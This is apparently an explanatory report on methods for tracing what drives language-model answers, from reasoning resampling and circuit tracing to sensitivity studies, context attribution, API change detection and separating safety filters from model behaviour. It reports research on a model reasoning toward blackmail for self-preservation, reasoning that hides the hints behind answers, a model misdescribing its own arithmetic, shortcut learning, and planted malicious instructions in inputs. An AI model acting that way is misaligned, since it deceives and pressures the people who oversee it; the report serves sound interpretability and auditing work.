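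Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival outweighs other ethical considerations, disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly affected the outcome. Macar and colleagues measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and found values of about 0.001 to 0.003. For an even choice between two options, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A concern for survival could still have influenced the model without appearing in the self-preservation sentences.

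How a researcher edits the reasoning also affects the result. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects were more similar, with handwritten sentences changing the model's plan in 65% of blackmail cases and the model's own sentences in 67%, but the model seems to have returned to its original plan more often after a handwritten sentence. A researcher who tried only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence on the decision.

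Reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), when a hint in the question changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may differ. Omission seems even more common in hiring tests, where changing a candidate's name can change the decision. According to Macar and colleagues, such biases virtually never appear in the reasoning.

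Macar and colleagues also examined how an unmentioned hint influences the reasoning. They found 40 exam questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer it suggested. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first part of this reasoning 100 times.

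The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint appears to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider; the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present. A bias in an answer about rent could build up in the same way, through the facts the model recalls and the objections it pursues. Testing one sentence at a time might then find no important sentence.

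### Agent logs and tool traces

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a database. Its log records which tools it called, in what order, and what they returned. Unlike written reasoning, the log comes from the surrounding software rather than the model, so it is good evidence of what information reached the model. It doesn't show which of that information affected the answer.

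Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* that a plausible log can mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether a receptor on an immune cell would bind to a particular peptide, a short piece of protein. Each case came with the output of five biology tools. On peptides absent from its training examples, the model reached an AUROC of 0.81, while a version without the tools scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The model therefore seemed to have learned to use the biological evidence.

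To check this, Liu and colleagues first trained a simple text classifier on each tool's output separately. The third tool's output predicted the right answers with an AUROC of 0.64, but the five outputs together gave only 0.49 because irrelevant text obscured the signal. The useful part was a filename containing an identification number for the protein structure. The first two digits of that number alone predicted binding with an AUROC of 0.70.

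This showed that the shortcut existed, but not that the language model was using it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced every one of these numbers in the prompts with a placeholder and reran the model without retraining it. Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.50. As a control, they instead replaced the peptide sequences, so the model no longer had the sequence of one of the two molecules whose binding it was judging. The score was 0.82.

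The control makes it unlikely that just any large edit to the prompts would have caused the drop. However, replacing headings, tags and field names also lowered the model's score, to 0.52. The experiment involved only one small model and one task. Its result is an average over 4,898 cases, so it doesn't show what determined any single prediction. To study a single answer, a researcher could resample it with and without one tool result, in the same way as with a sentence.

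Outside researchers would find it difficult to follow an answer as current Claude models generate it. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic returns an error if a customer edits the system prompt, tools or earlier messages in a conversation and then sends back the encrypted reasoning that followed. Anthropic added this check because such edits could make Claude reveal its reasoning, which others could use to train competing models.

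Customers can drop the affected reasoning and continue. If a researcher did this only in the edited conversation, the comparison would mix the effects of the missing tool result and the missing reasoning. Dropping the reasoning from both versions would make the comparison fair, but the researcher would then be testing the model without the earlier reasoning that ordinary users' conversations normally keep.

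### Inspecting activations on a hosted model

Activations can reveal steps that never appear in the text, but few researchers have the hardware to run a very large model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to study one remotely. NNsight is a free extension of PyTorch, the software most researchers use for neural network experiments. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, hosts models and runs researchers' experiments on them.

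The researcher writes code that, for example, reads the activations in one layer or replaces them. NNsight first turns this code into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, a description of what to read or change and at which point in the model's calculation. NDIF then carries out these steps while the hosted model runs and returns the results. Because the experiment is separate from the running model, many researchers can share one copy of the model and the processors it runs on.

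NDIF serves models whose weights are already public. A company could use the same design for a closed model, but it would have to stop researchers from using the results to reconstruct the weights.

This kind of access lets researchers measure direct effects, which resampling can't isolate. Bogdan and colleagues blocked a model's attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. These changes correlated positively with their resampling results in 19 of 20 solutions, but the correlation averaged only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also captures indirect effects and contains random noise. A weakness of blocking attention is that it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The two methods are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

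Circuit tracing tries to map the calculation that produces a model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers first train a replacement for parts of the model. The replacement imitates those parts' calculations using features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers then run a prompt through the replacement and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. They discard the weakest connections to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to output.

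For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The method also showed that Claude had explained its own arithmetic inaccurately. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the approximate size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn in school.

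Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only part of what the model did. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model used one part of the prompt and not another. Long prompts are especially hard to analyse, and circuit tracing works best on examples much shorter than an essay-length answer about housing policy.

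Even a complete graph would show only how the model computed an answer, not which data it had learned that computation from. The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin could have come from an atlas, a news archive or thousands of unrelated pages, and the graph doesn't indicate which. Liu and colleagues could explain their model's shortcut because they also had its fine-tuning examples, in which numbers beginning with 21 tended to appear with binding and numbers beginning with 17 with no binding.

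For the rent question, a graph might show that the words "rent cap" activate features for protecting tenants, and that these push the answer toward approval. Articles in the pretraining data or annotators who preferred such answers could have created that connection. Repeating the trace on checkpoints from before and after preference tuning would help show which did, but wouldn't identify the articles or the annotators' judgments responsible.

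## Measuring how answers change with the input

A sensitivity study changes the question, or the text around it, and measures how the answers shift, whereas resampling and circuit tracing examine one answer to one question. It needs only black-box access, so it is the main experiment that outsiders can run on a closed model.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a researcher suspects that the assistant recommends rent caps more often to people who say they rent. They first need an outcome that is easy to count, such as whether an answer recommends a cap, and should set the rule for judging it before seeing any answers. If the API returns log-probabilities, the log-odds of the two verdicts can also serve as the outcome.

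The researcher then writes two versions of the prompt that differ in one feature, such as "I rent a flat here" and "I own a flat here". Comparing "I rent a flat here" with no sentence would be a weaker test, because any extra sentence might change the answers. The researcher sends both versions many times, in random order, and compares the share of answers that recommend a cap.

Comparing a single answer from each version gives almost no evidence of whether the input affects the answer. If the model recommends caps 60% of the time regardless of the user, two answers to the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time.

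### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of this variation comes from the random draw of each token. Users can sometimes turn the draw off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why answers still vary at this setting. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's contents affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

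*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in it. To save time, servers also reuse calculations for text they have already processed, which *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies as another source of variation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical noise has little effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A finely balanced verdict on rent caps would fall in that range.

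Random order protects the comparison from all this noise, because the noise then affects both versions alike. It also protects against a more dangerous problem, since the provider may change the system during the study. If every "rent" prompt ran on Monday and every "own" prompt on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look like an effect of the wording. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases, including infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

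To measure the noise, the researcher can add a no-change control by sending the same prompt under two labels and analysing the results as if the prompts differed. Any difference comes from noise. If such comparisons produce "significant" results much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is faulty.

### How many answers to collect

The number of answers needed for each version depends mainly on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of answers recommending a cap, the standard approximation is

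$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. For a rise from 20% to 25%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

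The study therefore needs about 2,180 answers in all. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 answers per version, and detecting a rise from 20% to 60% would take only about 20.

Testing many prompts requires a stricter standard. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated changes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them has an effect. Holm's correction reduces this risk by checking the $m$ p-values in order from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect.) The smallest must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With 20 changes, the strictest threshold is 0.0025, and detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at that level takes about 2,080 answers per version.

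The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other. Some wordings of the rent question will favour caps whoever is asking. With $m$ answers per wording and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 wordings, 55 answers each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,100 answers give about as much information as 300 independent ones. Even unlimited answers to those 20 wordings would give no more information than 400 independent ones, so a researcher who needs more than that has to write more wordings.

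It helps to use every wording in both versions, because the researcher can then calculate the difference for each wording and test the average of those differences. This cancels out any tendency of a wording to favour caps for everyone. The differences can still vary, because "I rent" may matter more in some wordings than in others.

### Stored memories and the choice of news sources

Hagar's TRACE framework runs a model inside open-source software that lets the researcher change the system prompt, the tools or the stored memories one at a time. Hagar's experiment on election questions, for example, used ten fixed search results for each question. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim.

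The 3,000 trials covered ten conditions, and each model answered each question ten times in each condition. One condition had no memory, and the other nine each had a short memory in a hidden message just before the question. Each trial with a memory was paired with a trial without one that used the same model, the same question and the same article order. To test for an effect, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within the pairs 100,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one.

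Hagar scored political balance by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles among the first three citations from the number of right-leaning ones, then dividing by the number of citations counted. A score of +1 means that all of them leaned right. The seven main results, averaged over the six models, were:

| Memory | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
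| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Is a Republican | Political balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Is a Democrat | Political balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Political balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
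| Distrusts mainstream media | Cites the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

All but the Democrat result remained significant after Holm's correction. Without any memory, all six models already leaned left in their first three citations, so they had less room to move further left. The difference between the two party memories therefore doesn't show that the models respond more to Republicans. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, two jobs with strong political associations in the United States, had no significant effect.

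The averages combine very different results across models. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles anyway, so a preferred publisher mostly moved up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so a memory could add a publisher they would otherwise have left out. For GPT-6 Luna, the right-leaning publisher appeared among the first three citations 58% of the time, up from 8%.

The increase in citing false or conspiratorial articles came mostly from Claude Opus 5.5, whose share of answers citing them rose from 24% to 54%. The three GPT models never cited these articles. The measure also counts answers that cited such an article to criticise it.

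The houseplant memory, which served as the control, had no detectable effect on average, but the intervals for publishers allowed for shifts of up to about seven points. Two individual models did seem to respond to it. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cited right-leaning publishers 20 points more often (uncorrected p = 0.022). Without correction, chance alone would produce one or two results like that across five outcomes for each of six models.

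The publisher effects are large and held up when Hagar left out any one question. They are less certain to hold for other questions, because the intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of these five. Hagar also warns that commercial products may behave differently and that their memories build up over many conversations.

### Finding the sentences that mattered

A sensitivity study tests a feature of the input that the researcher already suspects of affecting the answer. When the input is long, such as a set of retrieved articles, the researcher may not know which part to change. Context attribution instead searches the whole input for the parts that influenced the answer. The standard method is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024).

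The software splits the input into sentences and makes a set of shortened versions, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability. For each version it calculates $f(v)$, the probability that the model would write the original answer again, word for word. It then fits a linear model:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. If the weight is 2, keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the original answer by about 7.4. The left-hand side is almost the same as the log-probability for a long answer, because the exact wording of a long answer is always improbable.

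The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of versions of the input low, with 32 being enough for a 98-sentence input in one example.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the weights' accuracy by whether they predicted the effect of new random deletions. On two small open models and three sets of questions and news articles, ContextCite with 32 versions of the input matched or beat simpler approaches, including ranking sentences by their similarity to the answer. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the input and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

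The researchers planted a string of characters in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a model refuse to summarise it, and the model refused. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. This apparent mistake was informative, because the model refused even without the planted string.

The method has several weaknesses. If five sentences contain the same fact, deleting one doesn't change the answer, and a linear model may miss the importance of all five. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next, for example by leaving a "he" that now refers to someone else. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement may get no source because it follows from the first. A researcher can check a particular result by setting aside a few shortened versions of the input and testing whether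 the weights predict their effect on the answer.

Attribution with 32 versions of the input takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. Access to the model's internals can greatly reduce this. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method trained to use a model's attention weights to predict the effect of deletions. Training took about 64,000 runs of the model, but attributing each new answer then took less than half the time of a single run, with similar accuracy.

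ContextCite needs less than that, but it still needs the probability of a fixed answer under each shortened input. An API that gives log-probabilities only for text the model has just written does not provide this directly. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative for commercial APIs that return log-probabilities. The method uses earlier results to choose which pieces of the input to delete next. In one test with a capped number of calls, deleting the three pieces it ranked highest lowered the answer's average log-likelihood by 0.917, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for pieces chosen at random.

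Without log-probabilities, the researcher must generate new answers and compare them. The exact wording of a long answer will almost never recur, so the researcher has to measure something coarser, such as the verdict on rent caps or a similarity score like the one *llmSHAP* (2025) uses. Each call also provides much less information, because it returns one random answer instead of a probability. Every call still tests all the sentences at once, because it omits about half of them. But detecting a sentence that raises support for caps from 20% to 25% would take about 2,180 calls instead of 32, before any correction for testing many sentences.

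A proxy model could supply the missing probabilities, with some loss of accuracy. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller proxies gave results less faithful to the target model.

### Checking that the API still serves the same model

Sending queries in random order keeps an unannounced update to the model from looking like an effect of the input, but the results then combine answers from two systems. A researcher who wants to repeat the work next month also needs to know whether the system has changed. Several tests check for this by treating the model's answers as samples and comparing two sets to see whether they could have come from the same distribution.

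Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare texts token by token. If $k(y,y')$ is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, their measure of the distance between sources $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The test's measure of difference is zero when answers from different sources match each other as often as answers from the same source do. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

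The test can miss a partial substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to another model, the test detected the substitution little more often than it raised false alarms. Differences in the software that runs the model also produced false results.

Log-probabilities make testing far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", records the log-probabilities of the reply's first token, and checks whether their averages have changed. On open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

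Researchers followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change, and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes how to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The researcher looks for prompts where, at temperature zero, the first token of the answer varies between identical requests because the top tokens are nearly tied. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to break such a tie, so that the model gives the same first token every time. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

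Neither method would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because its customers can't see log-probabilities or set the temperature. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It repeatedly asks the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents in total, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models. Miao, Huang and colleagues designed it to check companies that resell access to other companies' models, but a researcher could also use it to compare a model's choices at the start and end of a study.

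A positive result doesn't identify what changed. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could produce one even when the model stayed the same. This matters less for a sensitivity study, because either a new hidden instruction or new weights can spoil the comparison.

### From the prompt to the training

A sensitivity study changes the input $x$ or the surrounding text $s$ and keeps the weights fixed. It can therefore show that a word in the prompt changed the answers, but not how the model came to respond to that word.

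Suppose adding "I rent a flat here" to a prompt raises the share of answers recommending a rent cap from 20% to 60%. The model may have read thousands of forum posts in which renters supported caps, or annotators who liked agreement may have taught it to side with whoever is asking. The experiment would give the same result either way, and a larger sample would only measure the effect more precisely.

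Context attribution has the same limit. If no sentence of the input gets a high score, the model may have relied on something it learned in pretraining, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, but the scores don't identify which text it learned this from.

Further prompts can narrow the possible explanations. If the model also sides with users on questions where renters and owners have no typical opinion, a general habit of agreement becomes more likely. Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference tuning would again be a stronger test. If the 40-point gap existed before tuning, the annotators could not have created it, and researchers could look for its cause in the training text.

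## Measuring the effect of filters and instructions around the model

A sensitivity study measures the whole product. If saying "I rent a flat here" doubles the number of refusals, the model may have refused more often, or a filter may have reacted to the sentence before the model received it. To tell these apart, a researcher must know which parts of the system can change an answer and what traces they leave.

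### What each layer leaves visible

An input classifier is a separate AI system that reads the request and can block it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Rerouting passes the request to a different model. The system prompt and any training-data filter can also change the answer.

| Layer | Possible sign from outside | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
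| Input classifier | A refusal code and no answer | Whether the model would have refused anyway |
| Output classifier | A refusal code after part of an answer | How the answer would have continued |
| Rerouting | A different model name in the response | How the requested model would have answered |
| System prompt | Different answers in the app and the raw API | Which instruction mattered, or whether another difference between the two did |
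| Training-data filter | None, beyond gaps in the model's knowledge | Whether the developer removed the text or never had it |

In Anthropic's API, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response with the stop code "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually includes a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists two other kinds of refusal. A request that fails a validation or copyright check returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text without a special code.

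On this account, the stop code separates the filter's refusals from the model's. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in June, in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's site, that both return the code "refusal" and only the category tells them apart. If the API has changed since then, a researcher who compared counts of codes from before and after the change could conclude that the filter was refusing less and the model more, even though neither had behaved differently. The category doesn't always tell them apart either, because it can be empty.

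The wording of a refusal is even weaker evidence, because "I can't help with that" may be something the model learned in preference tuning, a response to an instruction in the system prompt, or a fixed message that an app displays when a filter blocks a request.

The sign can also depend on how the researcher collects answers. A customer who streams an answer may see part of it before the classifier stops it. If the customer instead waits for the complete response and has set up a second model as a fallback, the API drops the unfinished text and returns only the second model's answer. The classifier then seems to have acted before the first model wrote anything, although the usage record still counts the dropped tokens.

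Differences between a model's responses in an app and through the raw API can be a sign of a system prompt's effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, largely fixed this. A researcher who tested the model through the API without that prompt would have seen the weaker responses. The app may also add memories and tools, so the difference between app and API reflects the combined effect of all these additions.

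### Requests for Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 answered

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would tell users every time a request went to Opus 4.8, that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests, and that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

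The rate of rerouting varied by subject around that average. The news article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

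Together, the two figures set a lower limit on Fable's own score, though neither is that score. The gap between them means that Opus correctly answered about 37.6% of all the questions, so Fable answered at most 62.4%. Fable got 55.56% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on the ones it answered was at least 89%.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now takes over for biology requests and some requests about developing large language models, while Opus 4.8 still handles cybersecurity. The apps switch by default and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The API returns a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. In an experiment like Hagar's, a memory could change the answer by triggering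 a classifier.

Once a conversation in the API has fallen back to a second model, later requests may go straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers lack the marker that normally shows a switch, so researchers should check the model name and usage record for every answer. These checks won't reveal a change to the classifier itself. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension, it said that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A study that ran before and after the change could have recorded more refusals even though the model's weights were the same.

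Anthropic originally did not plan to tell users when one of Fable's safeguards affected their requests. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to its activations or attaching a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

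Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In its explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard could also be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard a visible fallback. Under the original policy, an outsider would have seen only unusually poor answers on one subject and might reasonably have blamed the model's training.

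### Testing a filter on its own

Some companies sell filters as separate products, so researchers can test them without a language model. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. It used four datasets that people had already labelled, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives the results for two of them, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Civil Comments contains longer, openly hateful comments, and ToxiGen contains machine-written text whose hatred is mostly implied.

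| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is doubtful, because Hartmann and colleagues also report an accuracy of 70.3% for it on ToxiGen. On a balanced dataset, that would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

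The services return scores, and each customer sets the score at which the software acts. This threshold greatly affects accuracy. Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, classified only 61.6% of the ToxiGen texts correctly, but its AUROC of 0.83 shows that it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones much better than that accuracy suggests. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

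Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the group named in a sentence. Naming LGBTQIA+ people instead of a majority group raised the average hate score in every service and sample. A chat assistant with a filter like this around it would refuse more questions about gay people than about straight people, even if the model treated both alike. Researchers running a sensitivity study on the whole product would detect the difference and could easily attribute it to the model.

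These error rates are for services from 2024, and a company may use different classifiers for its own chatbot. Testing a filter separately also shows only how it scores a text, so a researcher would still need the provider's records to know whether the filter acted in a particular conversation.

### What a provider would have to expose

Researchers first need the filter's score for each request and the threshold. If mentioning renters raises the score from 0.20 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50, the product behaves as before, but the filter is sensitive to the subject. Another user who phrases the question slightly differently may get a refusal.

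Researchers also need a record of which layer acted. Anthropic already provides part of this, since its responses can list each model that handled a request and the category of each refusal. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, stores these details with the test results, including every category that a request triggered. Anthropic's documented refusal fields do not include a score.

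Even a complete record contains only what happened. When an input classifier blocks a question, the model never receives it, so there is no record of whether the model would have refused it. To find out, the provider has to run test versions with one layer switched off at a time.

Anthropic has already built versions of this kind. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some of the safeguards lifted, and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions from before and after harmlessness training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Offering the model with and without this training, and each of those with and without the filter, would give four versions, enough to separate the effect of the training from that of the filter.

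### Dividing a refusal rate between tuning and a filter

Suppose a provider sends the same harmless questions about housing law to four versions of its assistant. The refusal rates below are invented, and a real test would need enough answers to tell the differences from noise.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without preference tuning | 6% | 20% |
| With preference tuning | 30% | 38% |

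Together, tuning and the filter raise refusals by 32 percentage points. The filter's share of that increase depends on whether it is counted before or after tuning. Adding the filter to the untuned model raises refusals by 14 points, from 6% to 20%, while adding it to the tuned model raises them by 8, from 30% to 38%.

The filter adds less to the tuned model partly because fewer answers are left to block. The untuned model would have answered 94 of every 100 questions, and the filter stopped 14 of those answers, or about 15%. At that rate, filtering the tuned model's 70 answers would have raised refusals by 10.4 points. They rose by only 8, so the filter tends to block questions that the tuned model refuses anyway.

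One way to divide the credit is to average over both orders. If $r_0$, $r_F$, $r_T$ and $r_{FT}$ are the refusal rates with neither, the filter only, tuning only and both, the shares are

$$\text{filter}=\frac{(r_F-r_0)+(r_{FT}-r_T)}{2}=\frac{14+8}{2}=11$$

$$\text{tuning}=\frac{(r_T-r_0)+(r_{FT}-r_F)}{2}=\frac{24+18}{2}=21$$

which add up to the full 32 points. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Hartmann and colleagues used the same idea to divide a text's hate score among its words.

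The averages are a fair way to share credit, but they don't predict what would happen if the provider changed something. If it switched the filter off, refusals would fall by 8 points, not by the filter's average of 11. Identifying the preference judgments behind the tuning share takes other methods.

Counting stop codes would give another figure. If the filter reads only the question, it blocks the same questions in both versions. It raised refusals in the untuned version by 14 points, to 20%, so it must block between 14% and 20% of questions. Counting stop codes would therefore attribute at least 14 of the tuned version's 38 refusals per hundred questions to the filter, although switching it off would prevent only 8.

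Each added layer doubles the number of test versions. Adding a system prompt would require eight versions, and also adding rerouting would require sixteen. A provider could offer fewer by testing only the layers recorded as acting on the questions under study.

### Comparing models trained with and without a data filter

Nobody can switch off a training-data filter in a finished model, so the clean test of its effect is to train two models the same way, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

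In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless questions on nearby topics. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered model repeated some of its text to replace what was removed.

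| Test | Unfiltered | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, choosing among four listed answers | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Biology, scoring each answer separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing on the second biology test, which prevents the model from comparing the options. Three other versions of the filter gave similar results on biology, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The general averages of the four filtered models ranged from 55.53% to 57.88%, so the half-point loss in the table is too small to interpret.

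When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models trained on filtered data did well. Users of an assistant with web search might therefore not notice that the developer had removed a subject from its training data. To measure the filter's effect, a researcher should test the model without retrieved material.

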